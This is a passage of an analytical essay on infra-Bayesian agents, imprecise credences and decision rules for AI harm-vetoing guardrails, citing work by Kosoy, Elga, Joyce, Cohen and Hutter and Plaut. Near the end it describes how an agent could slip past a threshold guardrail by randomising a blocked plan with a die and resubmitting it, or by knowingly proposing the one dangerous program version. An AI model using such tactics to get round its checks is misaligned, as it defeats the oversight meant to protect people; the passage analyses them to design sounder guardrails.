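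The infra-Bayesian agent was tested on a bandit with Knightian uncertainty. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process sets both probabilities afresh at every step, so past rewards don't help predict future ones. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

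The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. An agent certain that the first arm is better will always pick it, and could lose 0.5 per step relative to the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second arm and can lose at most 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would also pick the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that some priors lead to bad choices here, not that every Bayesian agent does worse.

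The second test was Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. The opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the opaque box is therefore better when α is above 0.55. The agent consistently did so above this value and took both boxes below it.

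It could do so because it evaluates whole policies and lets the box's contents depend on the policy. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty.

The implementation handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Its problems have no states, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. It therefore does not test cases where an AI system's early actions make later harm more or less likely.

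### The truth must still be in some hypothesis

If every hypothesis is false, the regret bounds give no protection. For example, the storm hypothesis would be false if climate change raised the rate of harm on stormy days to 40 per cent, and an agent that relied on it could be badly wrong.

Proponents reply that a hypothesis can be true and useful without describing the world completely, since even a very complex world can have simple regularities that an agent can exploit. A designer can also include the hypothesis that anything might happen, which is certainly true but supports no useful guarantee. The designer must therefore assume that some hypothesis is both true and narrow enough to be useful. This assumption is far more plausible than realizability, but designers still have to defend it for each application.

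### A guarantee of value is not a cap on harm

Infra-Bayesian theorems concern expected value, whereas a guardrail has to bound the probability of harm. If a policy earns 1 when it causes no harm and 0 when it does, a worst-case expected value of 0.99 means the upper probability of harm is 0.01. But if the reward also counts useful output, a policy can make up for harm by producing more, so a high expected value doesn't guarantee a low probability of harm.

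Even when the reward measures only safety, the guarantee covers the whole policy rather than the next action. Suppose the values in the pump example are probabilities of avoiding harm. Once the light is on, running the pump slowly causes harm with probability 0.9 if it is leaking. The infra-Bayesian agent still runs it slowly, because that is part of the plan with the best guarantee for the whole day. A guardrail that assessed only this action would compute an upper probability of harm of 0.9.

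The learning results also allow mistakes while the agent learns. If each harmful event reduces reward by one unit, a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds could include 100 harmful events that a better-informed agent would have avoided. IUCB acts on the most optimistic hypothesis that fits the data, which is the opposite of what a cautious guardrail does. This is reasonable if the agent can recover from a bad round, but not if one mistake could be fatal. Kosoy regards such irreversible mistakes as largely a separate problem from the lack of a true theory.

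Appel and Kosoy's forecasting method comes closer to a harm bound. If the reward is 1 for no harm and 0 for harm, their theorem limits how far the forecasts underestimate harm on average. With a δ of 0.05, the average underestimate is at most about 4 percentage points over 10,000 rounds and 0.4 points over a million. The limit is on the average over the actions the agent takes, so the forecast of harm for one rare and deadly action could still be far too low.

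### Is worst-case choice too timid?

A third experiment by Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. One arm of a bandit gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better arm sometimes gave a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better but not to whether the world was risky.

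When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret relative to the best policy was 9.6. A simple Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well. One whose prior assumed that only 1 per cent of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610 and a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes but a median regret of 39.6, because it kept choosing the arm with the lower reward. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4 and a catastrophe rate of 1.5 per cent.

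Proponents answer the objection that the agent is too timid by noting that it assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and can weight the hypotheses. For example, a person might die of a stroke in the next minute, but a hypothesis that puts a low limit on this probability can gain weight from experience, and the agent can then plan for the future. Appel and Kosoy add that an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Adding vaguer hypotheses does not lower this benchmark.

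This reply depends on which uncertainties the designers choose to weight. In the third experiment, assigning weights to the risky and safe worlds would have let the agent use the better arm when risk was rare. But it would also have made the agent an ordinary Bayesian, and with a weight of 1 per cent on risky worlds, the agent would have had the same 65 per cent catastrophe rate when nearly all worlds were risky.

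## Should degrees of belief be single numbers?

An infra-Bayesian designer chooses which uncertainties to weight. Leaving some unweighted is reasonable only if the evidence sometimes fails to justify any particular weight, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this ever happens. They call a degree of belief a credence, which is sharp if it is expressed by a single number and imprecise if it is expressed by a set of probability distributions. Their dispute is about what the evidence justifies, so unlimited computing power would not resolve it.

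### The case for sets

The best-known example comes from a paper against imprecise credences, Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste. There are no statistics about such bags and no symmetries to reason from, so 54 per cent seems no better an answer than 18 or 91.

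The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all concluded that a reasoner in this position should not pick a single number. Levi thought any choice would be unwarranted and arbitrary. Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Joyce thought the right response to incomplete or ambiguous evidence is to adopt the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not exclude.

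*Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) discusses one of Joyce's arguments. A factory makes coins with every possible bias, and you have one of them. If you treat all biases as equally likely, your credence in heads is 1/2, which looks modest. But the same assumption makes every number of heads in 100 tosses equally likely, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101, slightly more than 1/6. You should therefore prefer betting on fewer than 17 heads to betting that a fair die will land on one. Joyce doubts that ignorance about a coin can justify such a specific preference.

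Joyce also distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight, an idea that goes back to John Maynard Keynes. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a thousand tosses, and a second coin, whose bias is unknown, has never been tossed. The evidence about each coin is evenly balanced, but there is far more of it about the first. A sharp credence of 1/2 in heads for both coins hides this difference. Someone who uses sets of credences can assign 1/2 to the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the second.

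Defenders of sharp credences reply that the two coins differ in how their probabilities respond to new evidence. If all biases are equally likely for the untested coin, three heads in a row raise its probability of heads from 1/2 to 4/5, but barely change the tested coin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that it does not justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin.

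A similar preference appears with an urn of red, blue and yellow marbles, where only the share of red is known. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet against red than against blue. No assignment of single probabilities supports both preferences, because red would have to be both more and less probable than blue. Credal sets can explain the pattern as a dislike of unknown odds. Alternatively, people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has arranged the odds.

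### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that there is no good account of how to act on an imprecise credence. Suppose Sally's credence that it will rain tomorrow spans 10 to 80 per cent. A bookmaker offers her bet A and, immediately after she decides, bet B. She knows about both offers in advance, learns nothing about the weather between them and cares only about money.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected value if rain is 10% likely | Expected value if rain is 80% likely |
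|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Accepting both bets guarantees $5, so it is irrational to refuse both. Nobody with a sharp credence would refuse both, because A is attractive if the probability of rain is below 60 per cent and B is attractive if it is above 40 per cent. But Sally's range includes probabilities at which each bet is attractive and others at which it is not, so she seems free to refuse A and then refuse B.

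Elga considers several rules that would stop her and rejects them all. Under one rule, she bets as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her, but if her evidence is too thin to justify an exact credence, it seems too thin to justify an exact price. Under another, refusing A narrows her credence to between 60 and 80 per cent, which leads her to accept B. By the same logic, choosing to wear a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain, even though her choice is not evidence about the weather.

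She could also plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga compares this with a case where the bookmaker offers her only B. The possible payoffs from B and her beliefs about rain are the same in both cases, and she does not mind breaking plans. Elga concludes that if she can rationally refuse B in one case, she can rationally refuse it in the other.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the argument fails against one decision rule. Under this rule, Sally chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value and expects to do the same later. If she accepts A, she will go on to accept B, because both bets together guarantee $5 while A alone could have an expected value of −$5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too, because its expected value could be −$7.50. Her first decision is therefore between $5 and nothing, so she accepts A and then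 B. However, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they accept rules that permit Sally to refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets could still describe beliefs correctly even if no rule for acting on them were satisfactory. That is little help to a guardrail designer, who wants to use a set to decide what to allow.

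Elga's argument still has supporters. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, uses it to reject the claim that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another, a view that relies on imprecise credences. The post also links to the erratum, which shows that the two bets alone do not settle whether credences should be sharp.

### When evidence widens a credence

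The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle about how people with imprecise credences learn. In it, you know nothing about a statement X. A friend who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The friend then paints over the original markings and tosses the coin, which lands with "X" facing up. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

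Before the toss, the answer was 1/2. Now the coin has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. If x is your credence in X,

P(heads | "X" facing up) = (x/2) / (x/2 + (1 − x)/2) = x

If "not X" had faced up, the answer would have been 1 − x. Since you know nothing about X, x covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Your credence in heads therefore widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range, whichever side faces up. This effect, called dilation, occurs when every possible result of an observation would widen the range of probabilities for some event.

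White finds this absurd, because the visible side seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. It also conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which requires your present credence to match the credence you expect to have later. If you know that you'll soon have a wide credence whatever you see, you should apparently have it already. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of imprecise credences must then either find a good reason to reject the principle or accept that the credences in White's puzzle should be sharp.

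Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that dilation requires a possible dependence between the event and the observation. Pedersen and Wheeler explain and extend this result in *Demystifying Dilation*. If F is one of the observations that dilate an event E, any member of the credal set that gives the lowest value of P(E | F) makes E and F negatively correlated, and any member that gives the highest value makes them positively correlated.

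Dilation means that the lowest value of P(E | F) is below every member's P(E). Under a member that gives this lowest value, E is therefore less probable given F, so the two are negatively correlated. By the same reasoning, they are positively correlated under a member that gives the highest value. Dilation therefore cannot occur if E and F are independent under every member.

Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin, in which the second result may depend on the first in an unknown way. Let β be the probability that both tosses land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Then

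- P(first is heads | second is heads) = β / (1/2) = 2β
- P(first is heads | second is tails) = (1/2 − β) / (1/2) = 1 − 2β

Both expressions range from 0 to 1. The tosses always differ when β is 0, are independent when it is 1/4, and always match when it is 1/2. The second toss could therefore be conclusive evidence about the first, but nobody knows in which direction. On this view, dilation correctly reflects the unknown dependence between the tosses.

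The same explanation applies to White's coin. The visible side is irrelevant to heads only if x is exactly 1/2, and someone who knows nothing about X has no grounds for assuming this. The apparent conflict with the Reflection Principle is also less clear. A member of the credal set with x = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 if "X" faces up and 0.1 if "not X" does, which average to 1/2. Every member satisfies the principle individually. The two possible observations lead to different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same in both.

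The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a sharp credence never expects to lose by using free information. Dilation undermines this result for credal sets, so worst-case reasoners may pay to avoid free information. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but this sometimes requires departing from Bayes' rule.

### When evidence changes nothing

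A very wide credal set has the opposite problem, which philosophers call inertia. With theories A, B and C, a set containing every possible prior kept the same upper probability of harm however strongly the data favoured A.

Removing only the priors that are certain of one theory does not help, because finite evidence never narrows the range of a set that contains every credence strictly between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of their likelihoods. If the evidence favours a theory by a million to one, a prior that put the odds at a trillion to one against the theory still leaves them at a million to one against. However strong the evidence, the set contains priors extreme enough to outweigh it. Each member's credence would approach the truth with enough data, but at any given time some have hardly moved.

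Walley accepted this result. He thought the widest set was a suitable model of complete ignorance but not a useful one, and that slightly narrower sets could lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, if the lowest permitted credence in a theory is 0.01, evidence that favours the theory by a thousand to one raises that lowest credence to 0.91. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the widest set is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to drop members of the set that gave the evidence an extremely low probability, much as Löhr and colleagues drop badly fitting theories.

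These remedies weaken Joyce's original argument. His set was supposed to contain everything the evidence does not exclude, but when there is no evidence, a minimum credence of 0.01 is as much a choice as a sharp prior. A designer can defend the minimum as an explicit assumption but cannot claim that the evidence alone determined the set.

### Accuracy

Joyce also holds that credences are rational because of their accuracy, meaning their closeness to the truth. Philosophers measure accuracy with scoring rules such as the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between a credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.3 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means people always expect a lower penalty for reporting their actual credence than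 for reporting any other.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that Joyce cannot consistently hold both this view of rationality and his view that credences should be sets. Their argument relies on a theorem by Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane that no scoring rule for imprecise probabilities is strictly proper if the penalty has to be a single number.

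Suppose we extend the Brier score to the range from 0.2 to 0.8 and give this range the same penalty whether or not the event happens. A sharp credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 either way. If the range's penalty is higher than 0.25, reporting 0.5 always scores better. If it is lower, people whose credence is exactly 0.5 should report the range. If it is equal, nobody can improve their score by reporting the range rather than 0.5.

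One response is to score credences with several penalties instead of one. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane constructed a strictly proper rule of this kind, in which a later penalty matters only if the earlier ones tie. Defenders of sets can also deny that accuracy alone makes a credence rational, since they think a credence should reflect the amount of evidence too.

The theorem is not an argument against using a set to calculate a harm bound, because a bound is supposed to err on the high side. If the true probability of harm is 0.01, a cautious bound of 0.05 has a worse expected Brier score than 0.01, but it is still valid. The theorem is more of an obstacle to rewarding forecasters for reporting honest ranges, or training a neural network to report them, because rewards and training losses are usually single numbers.

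### Uncertainty about what to believe

Carr argues that imprecise evidence doesn't call for imprecise credences. If nothing justifies a credence of 0.44 in toothpaste instead of 0.45, it's hard to see what would justify the range from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.2 to 0.80001. If a defender of sets replies that both ranges are reasonable, a defender of sharp credences can say the same of several numbers. Using the whole range from 0 to 1 whenever the true chances are unknown would avoid an arbitrary boundary, but people hardly ever know the true chances, so almost all their uncertain beliefs would have the same range.

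A more promising option is to give each number in the range a weight, with less weight near the edges. A weighted average could then guide decisions and avoid Elga's problem. But Carr argues that these weights would be ordinary credences about which credence the evidence supports. Suppose someone gives weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent to the possibilities that the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The weighted average is 0.41, so the person has a sharp credence and is uncertain about what it is rational to believe.

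In Carr's view, imprecise evidence requires only this kind of uncertainty. A credence of 1/2 that the coin from Joyce's factory will land heads describes a person's state of mind, not the coin. That person can also doubt that the evidence justifies the credence, or that it justifies the bet on fewer than 17 heads.

Carr allows that the evidence may fail to settle which credence is rational, but argues that "indeterminacy in obligations doesn't entail an obligation to indeterminacy." For example, if you promise someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers and they wear a borderline shade, it may be indeterminate whether you owe the money, but you don't have to pay in some indeterminate way.

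Carr does not claim to refute every defence of sets. Carr also gives no answer to the toothpaste question, because the theory requires people to withhold judgment about which credence is rational. This position on belief may be consistent, but a guardrail still needs a number or a range to compare with its threshold. The weights could supply one, but Carr notes that people may be uncertain about those too.

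### What follows for a harm estimate

Dilation means that more data can loosen an upper probability. Suppose records show that one kind of action causes harm in 1 per cent of cases. Before each action, an indicator light shows green or red equally often, and nobody knows whether the colour is related to harm. The probability that the light is green and the action causes harm could be anything from 0 to 0.01. Given a green light, the probability of harm is therefore between 0 and 0.02, and the same is true given a red light. The upper probability of harm doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 whichever colour appears.

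A guardrail with a threshold of 0.015 would block the action if it used the light's reading and allow it otherwise. If the light had a hundred equally likely readings instead of two, the upper probability would rise to 1.

Whether ignoring the light is safe depends on how the AI system chooses when to act. If it acts regardless of the colour, 1 per cent of its actions cause harm. But if it acts only when the light is green, and all the harm occurs under green lights, the rate is 2 per cent. The looser bound covers this possibility, while the original bound of 0.01 would be too low.

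Recording the colour together with the outcome would eventually show whether the two are related. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that Bayesians who agree about which events have probability zero will almost certainly come to agree as they see more of the same data. But not every observation has to bring them closer together. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* describes cases where the spread of a credal set as a whole increases whatever the evidence turns out to be. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) reports that dilation can also persist as data accumulate without limit, in some models that use sets of priors to test Bayesian conclusions.

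A single number can leave out how much evidence supports it. Suppose a prior puts the average harm rate of a new kind of action at 1 per cent and carries as much weight as 100 observed cases. One new harmful case would raise the estimate to about 2 per cent. If the designers had already seen 100 harmful cases in 10,000 trials, the estimate would still start at 1 per cent, but the new case would raise it only to about 1.01 per cent. Before the new case, the probability that the true rate exceeds 2 per cent is about 13.5 per cent without the trials and practically zero with them. A guardrail that receives only the average therefore lacks information that the full posterior contains.

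The width of a credal set's range does not reliably show how much evidence there is. Two equally trustworthy witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range despite providing a lot of evidence. In White's puzzle, the range for heads starts narrow because the coin is fair, then widens after an observation, although nobody has lost any evidence. Designers who want a guardrail to treat well-tested and untested actions differently therefore need a separate measure of evidence, such as how far one more harmful case would move the estimate.

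## Which rule should decide whether to veto an action?

A credal set gives each action a range of harm probabilities. When the ranges of two actions overlap, they alone do not determine which action is safer, so a guardrail also needs a decision rule. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules, which can give different answers for the same set.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

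Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules using a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent. Someone has to choose one of six bets:

| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
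| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

The rules work as follows:

- **Gamma-maximin** picks the option with the best worst-case expected gain, which is bet 5. For losses such as harm, the same rule is called gamma-minimax and picks the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss.
- **Interval dominance** discards an option if its highest expected gain is below another option's lowest. This removes only bet 4, because 2.30 is less than the 2.35 that bet 5 guarantees.
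- **Maximality** discards an option if a single rival has a higher expected gain under every member of the set. This also removes bet 6, because bet 1 is better at every permitted probability of heads, even though their ranges overlap.
- **E-admissibility** keeps an option only if it is the best one under at least one member of the set. This leaves bets 1, 2 and 3.
- **The Hurwicz mixture**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected gains. With equal weights, it picks bet 3.

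Bet 5 has the best worst case of the six, but randomising between bets can do better. Picking bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 gives an expected gain of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. If randomising is allowed, maximality discards bet 5 too, and Troffaes notes that it then always agrees with E-admissibility. The two rules also agree whenever there are only two options, as when a guardrail must either allow an action or replace it with a fixed default.

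Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility leave fewer options as the credal set narrows, so the number left indicates how far the evidence settles the choice. Gamma-minimax usually picks a single option even under complete ignorance, so a guardrail that uses it will give a definite answer without showing how weak the grounds for it are.

### The axioms behind worst-case choice

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences amount to ranking options by their worst case. They assume that a person can compare any two options and that the comparisons are transitive. They also assume that the ranking is continuous, meaning that a sufficiently small change in the odds never reverses a strict preference. An option that is at least as good as another in every state of the world must rank at least as high.

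Two further axioms concern mixtures, in which a device with known odds selects the option. Under the first, uncertainty aversion, if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. Suppose a machine has either an electrical or a mechanical fault, nobody knows which, and each fault needs a different repair kit. Choosing one kit outright is certain to fail if it is the wrong one, but tossing a fair coin to choose gives a 50 per cent chance of success whatever the fault is. An uncertainty-averse person may therefore prefer the toss.

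The second is certainty independence, which requires that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome never changes their ranking. Classical expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, guaranteed or not. It therefore rules out preferring the coin toss, because someone indifferent between the kits would also have to be indifferent between either kit and the toss.

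Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of probability distributions, for some utility scale. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, the preferences determine the set uniquely.

The theorem gives guardrail designers only limited support. It derives the credal set from a person's preferences, not from evidence, so the set may not contain the true distribution, and the worst case over it may not be a valid harm bound. The theorem also assumes uncertainty aversion without justifying it. Someone who uses maximality or E-admissibility can reject its further assumption that any two options can be compared, and accept that the evidence sometimes supports no ranking.

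### When waiting is also dangerous

The choice of rule matters most when doing nothing is risky too. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient now or wait. Treatment causes harm with probability 0.001 under theory A, 0.01 under theory B and 0.2 under theory C. The theories' posteriors are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, respectively. Waiting causes equally serious harm with a probability between 0.02 and 0.03, whichever theory is true. The credal set contains every weighting of the three theories and every probability of harm from waiting in that range.

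| Rule | Score for acting | Score for waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0038 | 0.02 to 0.03 | Act |
| Gamma-minimax | 0.2 | 0.03 | Wait |
| Hurwicz, 5% weight on the worst case | 0.011 | 0.0205 | Act |
| Hurwicz, 20% weight on the worst case | 0.041 | 0.022 | Wait |

The other three rules exclude neither option. The range for acting, 0.001 to 0.2, overlaps the range for waiting, so interval dominance keeps both. Acting is safer if A is true and waiting is safer if C is true, so each option is best under some member of the set. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore also keep both. If waiting were slightly safer, with a range of, say, 0.019 to 0.029, all three rules would still keep both options.

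If the posterior weights are right, treating 10,000 such patients would harm about 38 of them, while waiting would harm between 200 and 300. If C is true, treatment would harm about 2,000. A designer who always regards waiting as the cautious choice therefore accepts considerable expected harm to avoid a less likely but larger harm.

The designers can break the tie without exact weights. If A remains ten times as probable as B, acting has the lower average harm when C's probability is below about 9 per cent, and waiting does when it is above about 14 per cent. To justify acting, the designers need only defend the claim that C is less than 9 per cent probable, and giving each theory a prior of at least 0.1 is enough to establish this. The updated range for acting, 0.0014 to 0.017, is then entirely below the range for waiting, so every rule favours acting.

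In this example, the choice of rule matters less than whether C is in the set and how much weight it can have. If the designers cannot defend any limit on C's probability, they can choose a degree of pessimism, as the Hurwicz mixture requires, or name a default for unresolved cases. Both are value judgments that they cannot settle with evidence. They can also look for another option, such as a quick test that would distinguish C from the other theories, or a human expert who can take over.

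### A veto is a constraint

A guardrail that blocks every action whose upper probability of harm exceeds a threshold uses a different rule from all of these. It sorts actions into allowed and blocked, without ranking those within either group. With a threshold of 0.05, it blocks treatment and allows waiting, as gamma-minimax would. With a threshold of 0.25, it allows both and leaves the choice to the agent. With a threshold of 0.025, it blocks both, and someone must decide what happens next.

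When every arm was blocked in the exploding-bandit experiment, the agent only lost some reward. A hospital or power grid can't stop operating so harmlessly, so its guardrail needs a second rule for when every action is blocked, such as choosing the one with the smallest upper probability of harm.

A threshold also violates certainty independence, which creates a loophole. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and two plans have upper probabilities of 0.04 and 0.2. The guardrail allows the first and blocks the second. Now suppose the agent changes each plan so that it rolls a ten-sided die, goes ahead only on a one, and otherwise does something harmless. The upper probabilities fall to 0.004 and 0.02, so both plans pass. The agent could keep resubmitting the second plan until it rolled a one and carried out the blocked action.

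### Asking a mentor

A single theory that overstates the danger of an untried action can make a worst-case guardrail block that action forever, because blocking it prevents the observation that would refute the theory.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) offers a solution. Its agent has a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose an action for the agent. The agent keeps a posterior over models of the world and another over models of the mentor. At each step, it collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a parameter β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

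A β of 0.95 selects theories A and B, and a β of 0.995 adds C. If reward depended only on avoiding harm, the agent would treat the patient at 0.95 and wait at 0.995.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

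Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least about as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened and that a computer can recognise within certain limits on time and memory:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior of the true world model, and c is the prior of an altered model divided by w. The altered model is identical to the true one until E happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models fit the data equally well, so the altered model's posterior remains c times the true model's. By the supermartingale argument that Bengio and colleagues later used, the true model's posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. If β is high enough, the altered model therefore stays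 in the worst-case search, where it assigns a value of zero to any policy that immediately causes E. The agent must then do something else or defer.

The altered model is the kind of alarmist theory that causes over-caution, but here it produces the safety guarantee. The designers do not need to describe E or even to have thought of it. If the mentor causes E and a positive reward follows, that observation refutes the altered model, and the agent may cause E itself from then on.

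The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, limiting the probability of failure to 5 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the truth starts with a much higher probability. The theorem also applies to beneficial events, so a highly pessimistic agent will probably leave many useful innovations to its mentor.

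The results assume that the true world model and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, so the results may not hold if either is missing. They also assume that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The agent can avoid a catastrophe altogether only if the mentor would not cause it either. The agent is computationally feasible only with very simple classes of models, and there is no limit on how long it may take to match the mentor.

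Matching the mentor also doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids ruining its prospects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison starts from whatever situation the agent has already reached. An agent that has ruined its prospects matches the mentor trivially, because the mentor could do no better from there. The safety theorem addresses this problem only for unprecedented events.

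Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help constantly or face situations in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are recoverable, their algorithm asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and both its rate of asking and its total extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero.

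The 2025 paper extends this approach to agents that also seek reward, and compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state. The number of requests for help grows at most roughly as T to the power of (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and other factors, this limits requests over a million steps to about 3 per cent of steps with one dimension and 53 per cent with ten. Plaut and colleagues avoid a posterior over world models, but they assume that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is. They acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available.

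### How the threshold depends on the number of decisions

A threshold that is safe for one action may be dangerous for thousands. If every permitted action has a harm probability of at most t, given everything that has happened so far, then over N actions

P(at least one harm) ≤ 1 − (1 − t)ᴺ ≤ N × t

To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the threshold must be about 0.0001 for a hundred actions and 0.00000001 for a million. The actions need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on earlier actions having caused no harm. Plaut and colleagues (2024) use the same reasoning to define an agent's performance as the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An average would be misleading because good results at other steps cannot make up for one irreparable mistake.

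Designers should assume that an agent will take as much risk as the rule permits. An agent that gains from risk, as in the exploding bandit, will tend to choose actions just below the veto threshold.

The plausible-set bound of Bengio and colleagues includes a second source of risk, the probability δ that misleading data exclude the true theory from the set. Because δ covers all N steps together, it is added only once, and the total risk is at most δ + N × t. Lowering the threshold t therefore cannot bring this bound below δ.

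In the three-theory example, C is always in the plausible set when δ is below 0.03. With any limit on total risk below 3 per cent, the guardrail must therefore account for C, which gives treatment a bound of 0.2. If the limit is 1 per cent, waiting also exceeds it, because its harm probability is at least 0.02. The designers must then relax the limit or find another option.

Dividing the permitted risk equally is wasteful if some actions need more of it than others. A guardrail could instead deduct each action's harm bound from a fixed risk budget. An action with a bound of 0.004 would then use as much of the budget as forty actions with bounds of 0.0001. This would also close the loophole with the ten-sided die, because every resubmission would use up more of the budget. But if the bounds were loose, say ten times the true risk, the system would have to stop after about a tenth of the work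 that its true risk would have allowed.

### An agent that keeps proposing

An agent may be able to propose thousands of versions of an action until one passes. An exactly calculated worst-case bound still holds for the action that passes if the true theory is in the credal set. A guardrail that uses a posterior average lacks this protection if the agent has more information than the guardrail.

Suppose exactly one of a hundred versions of a computer program would cause a disaster. The guardrail has no evidence about which one, so it gives each version a harm probability of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, all of them pass. This is reasonable if the agent picks a version without knowing which is dangerous. But an agent that knows which one it is and wants the disaster will propose that version, making the true probability of harm 1.

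If the credal set contains all hundred possibilities, the upper probability of harm is 1 for every version, so the worst-case guardrail blocks the 99 harmless versions along with the dangerous one. A Bayesian guardrail could instead treat the proposal as evidence. If it assigned a probability of 0.02 to the agent being malicious and knowing which version was dangerous, the probability of harm from any proposed version would rise to about 0.03, enough to block it. But this requires a model of what the agent knows and wants, which may be harder to justify than a model of the program.

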